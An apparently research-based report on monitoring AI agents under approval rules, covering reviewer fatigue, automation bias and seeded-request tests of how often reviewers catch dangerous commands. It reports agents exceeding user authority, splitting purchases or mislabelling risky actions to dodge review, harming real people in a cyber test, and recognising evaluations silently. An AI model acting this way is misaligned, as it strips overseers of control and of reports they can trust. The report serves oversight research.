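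The reform replaced the €300,000 limit with one of €100,000, and the excess below €300,000 disappeared in the appointed bodies. The old €200,000 limit still applied to urgent or unforeseeable works, and the excess there remained for those works. This is strong evidence that officials were responding to the limits and not just to round numbers.

An operator can run a cleaner version of this test by changing the limit for a random half of accounts. Lowering it to $400 is safer than raising it, because every purchase that needed approval before will still need it. The agents should learn of the new limit the same way they learned of the old one. Otherwise they may keep acting as if the limit were $500, and the operator will wrongly conclude that the limit doesn't matter.

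Here is what could happen in the invented deployment, with half of the 60 purchases in each group:

| Invented purchases a month | Limit stays at $500 | Limit moves to $400 and causes the excess | Limit moves to $400 but shop prices cause the excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $350 to $400 | 14 | 34 | 14 |
| $450 to $500 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

If the limit causes the excess, the group with the lower limit makes 20 fewer purchases between $450 and $500 than the other group. If purchases are independent, that difference is about three times its standard error (√(30 + 10), or 6.3). Repeat purchases by the same accounts would make the result less certain, so the test may need to run for several months.

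If the excess of purchases just under the limit moves when the limit changes, someone is responding to the limit, but not necessarily the agent. A user who dislikes waiting may have told the agent to keep every order under the limit. The operator should therefore read the users' instructions for a sample of the purchases and check what the agent bought. Splitting a purchase into two orders avoids the approval rules, but buying a cheaper monitor that meets the user's need does not.

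Avoidance isn't always harmful, either. Coviello and colleagues found that manipulated Italian contracts had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns, and concluded that officials were mostly getting around rules that were too strict. They also cite studies from the Czech Republic and Hungary in which harms such as higher prices and politically connected suppliers were more prominent. If the agents' small orders are sensible, the operator may want to raise the limit. But the operator should make that decision, because an agent that avoids review when making good purchases could also avoid it when making bad ones.

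### Work that moves into unreviewed categories

Many approval rules depend on categories instead of amounts, so looking for bunching won't detect avoidance of them. Avoidance would instead show up as growth in a category that needs no review while a similar category that does need review shrinks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested rules for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Of the 18 actions in the simulated day, 5 fell outside all four categories and ran without a prompt. This was by design, but any short list of rules leaves similar gaps.

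If the agent's own description sets the category, avoidance can look like a change in task mix. In the invented deployment, consequential actions fell from 2,000 to 1,000, and in the decomposition by task this change in mix accounted for 3.1 points of the fall in the request rate. Suppose the agents had actually taken 1,500 consequential actions in June but had described 500 of them as routine maintenance and made no requests on those. With correct labels, the request rate on consequential actions would be 20% instead of 30%. The task mix would explain only 1.3 points of the fall in the overall rate, and behaviour would explain 5.0 points instead of 3.2. An operator who trusted the descriptions would conclude that people were delegating half as much risky work, when the agents had taken another 500 risky actions without asking.

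Labels based on the tool an agent uses have a similar weakness. The software built for the permission study labels each tool by its name, description and accepted inputs, and ignores the details of each call. A messaging tool therefore gets the same label whether the agent writes to one colleague or every customer.

It is safer to classify actions by their effects, using records the agent can't edit. Bank statements show what it spent, mail server logs show whom it contacted, and backups show which files it deleted. For some tasks, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* compares the files before and after the agent's work instead of relying only on the agent's report.

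The operator can then match these effects to the approval requests. Suppose the June bank statement shows 250 payments, but the agents' log records only 235 of them as payments and the other 15 as "account maintenance". Someone should examine those 15 first. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a logging fault, but it can also reveal a category that lets actions bypass review.

### How often agents exceed their authority

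*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026) gives the broadest evidence on how often agents exceed what a user has authorised. For the study, researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill turned 44 real cases into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum, but not to post there. An agent that posts a reply has exceeded its authority even if it fixes the error.

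The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, and setups that completed more tasks were no better or worse at staying within bounds. The software mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the programs and 18.9% in the third, so an operator who changes only the software may also change how often the agent exceeds its authority.

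In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted malicious instructions. One of these ordinary pressures is a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. An approval rule creates a similar situation because it makes the permitted route slower.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task. An operator therefore has some reason to worry when agents start asking less often. But the study doesn't show that asking caused the better behaviour, and its simulated user always answered and never got tired of questions.

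The researchers built the tasks around situations that had led agents to misbehave, so the 19.2% also doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. It doesn't measure trigger avoidance specifically either, because the test software deliberately let agents take the forbidden actions, and in most cases they had no approval rule to avoid. However, the researchers may have missed some forbidden actions, because they counted only those they had listed for each task.

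Other tests also show large differences between models. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) compared shopping agents' behavior with where people draw the line on buying without asking, and found that the agents held back only partly and unevenly when the evidence for a purchase was weak. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. When someone asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. Operators should therefore repeat the checks for avoidance every time they change models.

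Agents have also exceeded their authority outside simulations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber test in which agents went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work.

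### Agents that suspect a test

Staged checks are less reliable if agents can recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses this problem. In tests by AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching the agent's messages for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases. The model's predecessor recognised fewer tests (72%) but said so more often (11%). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests suggest several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

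Suspecting a test doesn't always change an agent's behaviour, but it could distort a comparison between January and June. Suppose both agents avoid an approval rule in 10% of real opportunities and never do so when they suspect a test. If the January agent suspects half of the tests, it will avoid the rule in 5% of them. If the June agent suspects 80%, it will avoid the rule in only 2%. The measured rate would fall by more than half, although the agents behave identically in real work.

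Seeing an agent avoid a rule in a staged test is still useful evidence, but finding no avoidance is weak evidence that the agent won't avoid the rule elsewhere. Moving the limit on live accounts is less vulnerable to this problem, because the agents are making real purchases for real users. Bank statements and mail logs from past months are even less vulnerable, provided the agents didn't suspect a test at the time, because the agents can't change what they have already done.

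## What alarm and automation research shows about reviewers

The remaining explanation for a changed request rate is habitual approval by the people who answer the requests. Experiments on people who review agents' commands are few and recent. But hospitals have studied a similar problem for decades, because their equipment and software keep interrupting busy staff with warnings that usually don't matter.

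### Alarms in intensive care

Over 31 days in five intensive care units with 77 beds, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted 381,560 audible alarms from patient monitors. They give this as 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. (Dividing by all 77 beds gives only 160, so the figure presumably refers to occupied beds.)

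Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment, which leaves about 12 that a nurse needed to act on.

Alarm fatigue is the weaker response that develops when people receive many alarms, most of them false or unimportant. Drew and colleagues mention a hospital death, reported in 2010, in which a patient's heart stopped after several low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. Staff also silence alarms without checking the patient or turn them off permanently, much as Claude Code users choose "don't ask again". But Drew and colleagues measured alarms and not responses, so their study doesn't show how much the alarms weakened the staff's responses.

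More recent work has the same gap. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) report in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms call for a medical intervention, and that nobody yet knows whether removing the others would reduce alarm fatigue. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026) reviewed 67 studies of wearable monitors. The devices consistently helped staff notice deteriorating patients earlier, but they had mixed effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care, and they created new problems, including alarm overload. An agent that requests approval for more of the right actions could also have mixed results if its reviewers can't keep up.

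### Overload and desensitisation

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compares the two main explanations for why people stop responding to warnings. In cognitive overload, people receive more warnings than they have the time or attention to sort, so they dismiss important ones along with the rest. In desensitisation, people respond less to a warning the more often they have seen it, even if they have plenty of time.

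If reviewers are overloaded, their reviews should become more careful soon after the number of approval requests falls. If they are desensitised, their reviews should become less careful over the months even when the number stays the same, and changing how the requests look may help more than sending fewer.

Ancker and colleagues tested both accounts on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. Their software showed reminders about things like vaccines, and alerts about drug interactions and allergies. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given one. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, and the rest accepted 26.7%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one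 for the same patient in the same year.

The amount of work had no clear effect on how often clinicians accepted reminders. Those who saw more patients or had more visits accepted them about as often as their colleagues. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, although a decline would be expected if clinicians were becoming desensitised.

These results favour overload from the number and repetitiveness of the warnings, but they come from comparing clinicians with one another. A clinician who gets many reminders per visit probably has sicker patients, and the extra reminders may be less useful. The test of desensitisation was also small, with 46 clinicians. Their employer had used the same records system since 2003, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders before the six new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which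 responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

If the 30% figure did describe cause and effect, adding warnings would eventually reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician accepts 25% of reminders when there are two per visit. The rate would fall to 17.5% with three and 12.25% with four, so the number accepted per visit would rise from 0.50 to 0.53 and then fall to 0.49. An operator who keeps adding approval rules could likewise end up with reviewers examining fewer requests.

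### Why dismissing a warning can be right

Clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts, according to earlier research cited by Ancker and colleagues. Many of these overrides are justified. A doctor who knows a patient has safely taken two drugs together for years is right to dismiss the interaction warning every time it appears. For the typical clinician in the New York study, 32% of drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year.

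The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall. That could mean almost all the alerts were useless or that almost nobody read them. Ancker and colleagues couldn't judge each of the more than one million alerts, so they don't report what share of the overrides were justified. The 93% approval rate for Claude Code prompts is ambiguous in the same way.

Counting the overrides that were mistakes is more informative. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describe a study of warnings about prescribing for patients with kidney problems. Clinicians who received warnings tailored to the context made fewer inappropriate overrides than those who received standard ones. The equivalent measure for approval requests is the number of harmful actions that a reviewer allowed.

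Speed is also an uncertain sign of carelessness. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One described the routine as "it's an ECG one, cancel". Many felt they could recognise such alerts at a glance, and some said that even an alert they dismissed quickly had made them think. They may have overestimated themselves, and the researchers couldn't check this through interviews. Still, a developer who approves the same test command for the fortieth time may also need only a second to judge it.

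### Compliance and reliance

The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting a warning system. Compliance means responding when the system gives a warning, and reliance means carrying on without checking when it doesn't. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, while missed dangers mainly weaken reliance.

A compliant reviewer takes each approval request seriously, and a reliant one leaves the agent alone between requests. Pointless requests should therefore make reviewers take the others less seriously. Reviewers who find out that the agent failed to ask when it should have will probably start watching it more closely. But those who never see what it did without asking can keep relying on it for months, even if its recall is poor.

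People also respond to warnings more often when more of them are true. In experiments that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were genuine, a pattern called probability matching. Drew and colleagues found that 11.2% of the heart rhythm alarms they examined were true. A nurse who matched that rate and couldn't tell true alarms from false ones would respond to only 11.2% of the true ones.

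This is a poor strategy however serious an error would be. She should make the same comparison as an agent deciding whether to ask, and check every alarm if the loss from a check is less than 11.2% of the loss from missing a true alarm, and none if it is greater. A reviewer who can't tell requests apart at a glance should likewise either examine all requests of a given kind or ask the operator to stop sending them.

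### Missing what is rare

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are looking for it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students labelled images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students knew what share of the cells in each block were cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

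When the researchers took the majority answer of seven students, the miss rate did not fall and appeared to rise slightly. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about a cancerous cell, the majority is too. Reviewers of agents would do better if any one of them could stop an action. If three reviewers each independently missed 51.1% of harmful requests, 13% of those requests would get past all three. The real gain would be smaller because people tend to miss the same cases, and the reviewers would also refuse more requests unnecessarily.

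Part of the tendency to miss rare things is sensible. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, and let L be how many times likelier a request's details would be if it were harmful than if it were harmless. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the request is harmful are L × p/(1 − p). To keep expected costs down, a reviewer should refuse when

L > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong refusal)/(cost of a wrong approval)

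If 10% of requests are harmful and both errors are equally bad, L must exceed 9, so the reviewer needs strong evidence before refusing. If a wrong approval is fifty times as bad as a wrong refusal, L only has to exceed 0.18, and the reviewer should refuse even some requests that the details suggest are probably harmless. The students had no such reason to fear a miss. A habit of saying yes because nearly everything has been fine does much more harm when the reviewer is approving payments or deletions.

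It follows that a more accurate agent can make its reviewers worse, while better-chosen requests can make them better. Both are improvements in the agent, but they change the share of harmful requests in opposite directions:

| Invented month | Requests | Harmful requests | Share harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 1,200 | 36 | 3.0% |
| June, agent proposes half as many harmful actions | 1,200 | 18 | 1.5% |
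| June, agent drops 630 pointless requests | 570 | 36 | 6.3% |

Suppose the January reviewers caught 75% of the harmful requests and let 9 through. If the agent then proposed half as many harmful actions but the catch rate fell to 50%, the reviewers would still let 9 through. In general, if reviewers start with a catch rate of c and the number of harmful requests halves, the benefit disappears once the catch rate falls to 2c − 1. That is 80% for reviewers who started at 90% and zero for those who started at 50%, so the higher the starting catch rate, the smaller the drop that cancels the benefit.

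We don't know whether real reviewers would decline that much, because the lowest share tested in the blood cell experiment was 10%, well above any in the table. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a related argument about volume. For example, if AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who show that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as an AI system becomes more accurate.

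The best evidence that a higher share of targets helps comes from a field experiment by Epping and colleagues with 290 users of a medical labelling platform. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. A third of the images users saw were test images with feedback. For some users, 20% of these test images showed cancerous cells, and for others, 50% did. The 20% group missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the others. The 50% group missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

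The richer feedback mostly made people more willing to say "cancerous", rather than better at telling which cases were cancerous. For approval requests, a similar shift toward refusing is worthwhile if a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal. Test requests with feedback can therefore change how reviewers behave as well as measure it.

The form of the question mattered too. With 20% feedback, the majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells. When nine people instead gave the probability that a cell was cancerous, averaging their answers brought the miss rate as low as about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. That result came from using the test images to correct each person's answers and then the average itself. With only the first correction, the miss rate was about 55%. Few operators can afford nine reviewers per request, but even a single reviewer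 who answers "probably fine, 80%" gives the operator a reason to look again, which a plain yes does not.

### When the machine's advice is wrong

Unlike a bare alarm, an approval request comes with a proposed action and often the agent's reasons for it. This exposes reviewers to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described how this bias leads people to make errors of commission, by following wrong advice, and errors of omission, by missing problems because the machine didn't point them out. They found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

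A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues gave physicians a task similar to approving an AI's work. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. The study had no group working without AI, so we can't tell from it how many errors the physicians would have made themselves.

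*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of false statements and about the same share of missing information. AI judges, tested on a different task, had particular trouble noticing missing information. If the same is true when models review agents' requests, replacing a tired reviewer with a second model could let through more requests that fail to mention a side effect.

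Randomised trials offer better comparisons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically, and all could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

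NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. But the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so some of the difference reflects how much the correct advice helped that group. The trial can't separate this from the harm done to the other group.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients, randomly assigned to have an AI assistant or not. The physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the physicians' first diagnoses matched it. That figure alone would overstate overreliance, because 38.8%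 arrived at the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the suggestion. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the trial is compatible with a large effect or with none. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

Experience seems to partly protect reviewers from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and the very experienced ones 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Because the two groups performed almost equally well when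 the advice was correct, an operator can't identify strong reviewers by watching them approve an agent's good proposals.

Other studies found that reviewers deferred less, or that deferring was usually right. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, reports that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who disagreed with the AI's recommendation switched to it 79.2% of the time, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. So a reviewer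 who mostly agrees with a good agent may be making the best use of it.

Wrong advice was common in the experiments that planted it, affecting half the cases in the Pakistani trial's treatment group, 30% of the later mammograms and 22% of the message drafts. Reviewers of agents will usually see far fewer harmful requests, and research on rare targets suggests they would miss a larger share of them. Real consequences could make them more careful than volunteers in a simulation, but people also get used to consequences that almost never happen.

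It may help reviewers to form an opinion before seeing the machine's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance on matching faces fell steeply when AI predictions were wrong. It cites preliminary evidence that people overrely less on AI if they decide before seeing its prediction. For a large payment, a reviewer could see the invoice and enter the amount owed before the software shows what the agent proposes to pay. This would be impractical for every test command, so it suits only a few kinds of request.

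### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

When a tired nurse ignores an alarm, the ward carries on. An agent waits until someone answers its approval request, so ignoring the request stops the work. Tired reviewers want the work finished, so they take the easiest way to clear the request and approve it.

Drug alerts are therefore a better comparison than bedside alarms. A doctor placing an order has to get past the alert to finish, like a developer whose agent is waiting for approval. One junior doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues described becoming complacent and "going Yes, yes, yes, through all the tick boxes". But the doctor has chosen the drug and probably has a reason for it, while the developer may be seeing the agent's command for the first time.

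The comparison also understates the problem in one respect. At the bedside, alarm fatigue makes a nurse more likely to ignore alarms, while automation bias makes the nurse more likely to respond, even to false ones. With approval requests, both make a reviewer more likely to say yes, as does having rarely seen a harmful request. The log records the same approval in all these cases and when a careful reviewer approves.

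An operator can set unanswered requests to expire as refusals, which lets the agent move on to other work. A tired reviewer could then ignore a request without allowing the action or holding up everything else, though people in a hurry would still have a reason to click yes. The operator could also see neglect in the log, as a growing number of expired requests.

### Whether agents erode the skills of their reviewers

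Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", a problem they consider deeper than fatigue. To oversee an agent, a person has to follow what it is doing, know the work well enough to spot a mistake, and be willing to question a fluent explanation. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves. As agents take over more of it, reviewers get less practice, so they are least prepared to step in when the agent fails at something difficult. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

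They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, quick approvals from tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These give the next reviewer even less reason to look closely.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise in the middle of a long plan. They partly accept the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. They also doubt that better-aligned models will make reviewers unnecessary, because people tend to prefer agreeable, confident answers, and training on those preferences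 can reinforce the problem.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence that reviewers lose skill is weaker than the evidence that they become inattentive. The evidence for lost skill comes from developers' accounts of their own experience, research on automation in other fields, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this work tracked reviewers of agents over months to see whether they caught fewer harmful actions, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how these abilities decline in different deployments. The mammogram experiment supports one step of the argument, since experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better. But it compared different people at one time, so it didn't show anyone losing that ability.

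When an agent asks for approval less often, overloaded reviewers should start to catch more harmful requests within weeks. Reviewers who no longer understand the work would not improve just because they had more time for each request. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that such people regularly do some of the work without the agent. For example, a team that reviews payments might process one day's invoices by hand each month.

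## Measuring whether reviewers still examine requests

An operator who suspects that reviewers are approving requests out of habit will usually check the approval rate first, because it is already in the log. In the invented deployment, the rate was 93% in June, which could result from either careful or careless reviewing.

### One rate and three unknowns

Let b be the share of requests that a reviewer should refuse, h the catch rate on those bad requests and f the share of acceptable requests that they refuse by mistake. Reviewers then approve 1 − f of the acceptable requests and 1 − h of the bad ones:

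approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − h)

Very different values of b, h and f give the same approval rate:

| Bad requests (b) | Catch rate (h) | Wrongful refusals (f) | Approval rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 3% | 3% | 97% |

In the first row, reviewers stop every bad request. In the second, they let through seven bad requests in every hundred. In the third, they read nothing and refuse 3% of requests at random, so the approval rate is 97% whatever the agent proposes.

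An operator who knows from another source what share of requests are bad (b) can use the approval rate to calculate the highest possible catch rate. If 10% of requests are bad and reviewers refuse 3% of all requests, they catch at most 30% of the bad ones.

Watching the approval rate over time doesn't help much either. If 3% of requests are bad and the catch rate falls from 85% to 45%, the approval rate rises by only 1.2 points (3% of 40 points). With 570 requests a month, chance alone typically moves it by about one point. The approval rate would also rise if the agent proposed fewer bad actions.

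### The experiment with 1,053 testers

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become Claude Code's default, it published an experiment that measured the catch rate directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

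The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in this table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, they would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

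With so many testers, chance accounts for only about two points either way in the 13.6%. The study's design is a larger source of doubt. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and its announcement neither lists the commands nor gives the testers' refusal rate for harmless prompts. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. If they assumed the test machine was disposable, they may have approved deletions they would refuse at work. But knowing about the evaluation could also have made them more careful.

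Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result describes the group, not any individual. Perhaps every tester had a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or perhaps one tester in seven notices nearly everything. In the second case, an operator could send the riskiest requests to the people who notice.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers, because the figures compare different people and Anthropic doesn't state that the vendor chose each command's position at random. A tester who reads every prompt gets through fewer of them in an hour, so the late commands may have gone mostly to people who had been clicking quickly from the start. Choosing the position at random before each session would largely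 solve this problem.

The software developer Simon Willison responded the next day. He agreed that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't make them safe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of another claim in the announcement, that auto mode had stopped every attack in a test with planted instructions. He doubted it could catch a malicious package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running a project's tests.

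Auto mode's catch rate depends on the test. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Higher catch rates in other experiments

People have done much better in experiments where reviewing was their only job. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a plain prompt contains no sign of a problem.

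The best of their four prompt designs repeated the user's original restriction, gave the exact action and described the combined effect of the earlier steps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people approved or denied every action in a simulated day. The results of the three experiments differ widely:

| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Catch rate | Acceptable requests refused |
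|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Simulated day, every action reviewed | 39% | 60% | 6% |

The low figure for Anthropic's testers fits the finding that people miss rare dangers more often than common ones. But the testers were in the middle of coding work, and the experiments used different tasks and different kinds of bad request, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

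The gain from better prompts came mostly from added information. Volunteers who saw the same facts in a plain chronological log caught 67.5% of the bad requests, and the further rise to 76% with the better prompts could be due to chance. An operator who redesigns the prompts between January and June therefore can't interpret a change in the catch rate as a change in how hard reviewers are trying.

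### Refusals of prompts and plans

Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval before starting work. Anthropic reports that users refuse 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission prompts, and suggests that many people approve the prompts by reflex.

Users who send back 39% of plans clearly don't approve everything automatically. But their higher refusal rate for plans than for permission prompts doesn't show that they read plans more carefully, because plans may give them more to object to. Suppose users catch 75% of the prompts and plans they would object to, and refuse nothing else. They would refuse 3% of prompts if 4% were objectionable, and 39% of plans if 52% were. The higher rate for plans is believable because a plan is a draft, and people send drafts back for small changes.

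Anthropic has published two approval rates for permission prompts, 93% in March and 97% in August. Neither publication defines the period, the users or the kinds of prompt it covers, so the fall in refusals from 7% to 3% may not mean that users behaved differently. For example, if the March figure included plans, with one plan for every eight single prompts, users who refused 3% of single prompts and 39% of plans would have refused 7% overall, even if their behaviour was the same in both months.

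Changes in the users or the agent may also explain the higher approval rate. Some people have moved from manual prompts to auto mode, and those who still use manual prompts may approve more. Newer models may propose fewer bad actions. Saved allow-rules are a less likely explanation, because they mostly remove prompts that people would have approved, and so lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts. Without knowing how each figure was defined, an operator shouldn't treat the two as a trend.

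### Seeded requests

Asking reviewers whether they read requests is a useful first step, but their answers are only impressions of their own habits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Reviewing an agent's code carefully isn't a reliable sign that someone examines its requests, either. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some of its actions without close review.

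Operators can measure the catch rate directly with seeded requests, which are harmless tests made to look dangerous and placed among the real requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends such tests and suggests replaying near misses. Near misses are a good source because an agent actually proposed them. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists a similar exercise called "mystery shopping".

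To run the test, the software holds back a real request and shows the seeded one first, in the same format. It never runs the seeded command, even if the reviewer approves it. It records the answer, explains that the seeded one was a test, and shows the real request. The explanation also trains the reviewer, so an operator who only wants to measure can postpone it until the end of the month.

In the invented deployment, reviewers refused 34 of 40 seeded requests in January (85%) and 18 of 40 in June (45%). With so few tests, the operator should report a range. A common method, the Wilson interval, calculates a 95% range from the observed share p and the number of tests n:

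[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

This gives about 71% to 93% for January and 31% to 60% for June. The months differ by 40 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.7, so chance is a poor explanation if the answers are independent.

The answers probably aren't quite independent, because the same few people give many of them. Suppose eight reviewers each answered five seeded requests a month, and two answers from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error grows to 14.4 points, and the 95% range for the fall becomes 12 to 68 points. The reviewers have still got worse, but the operator can't be sure by how much.

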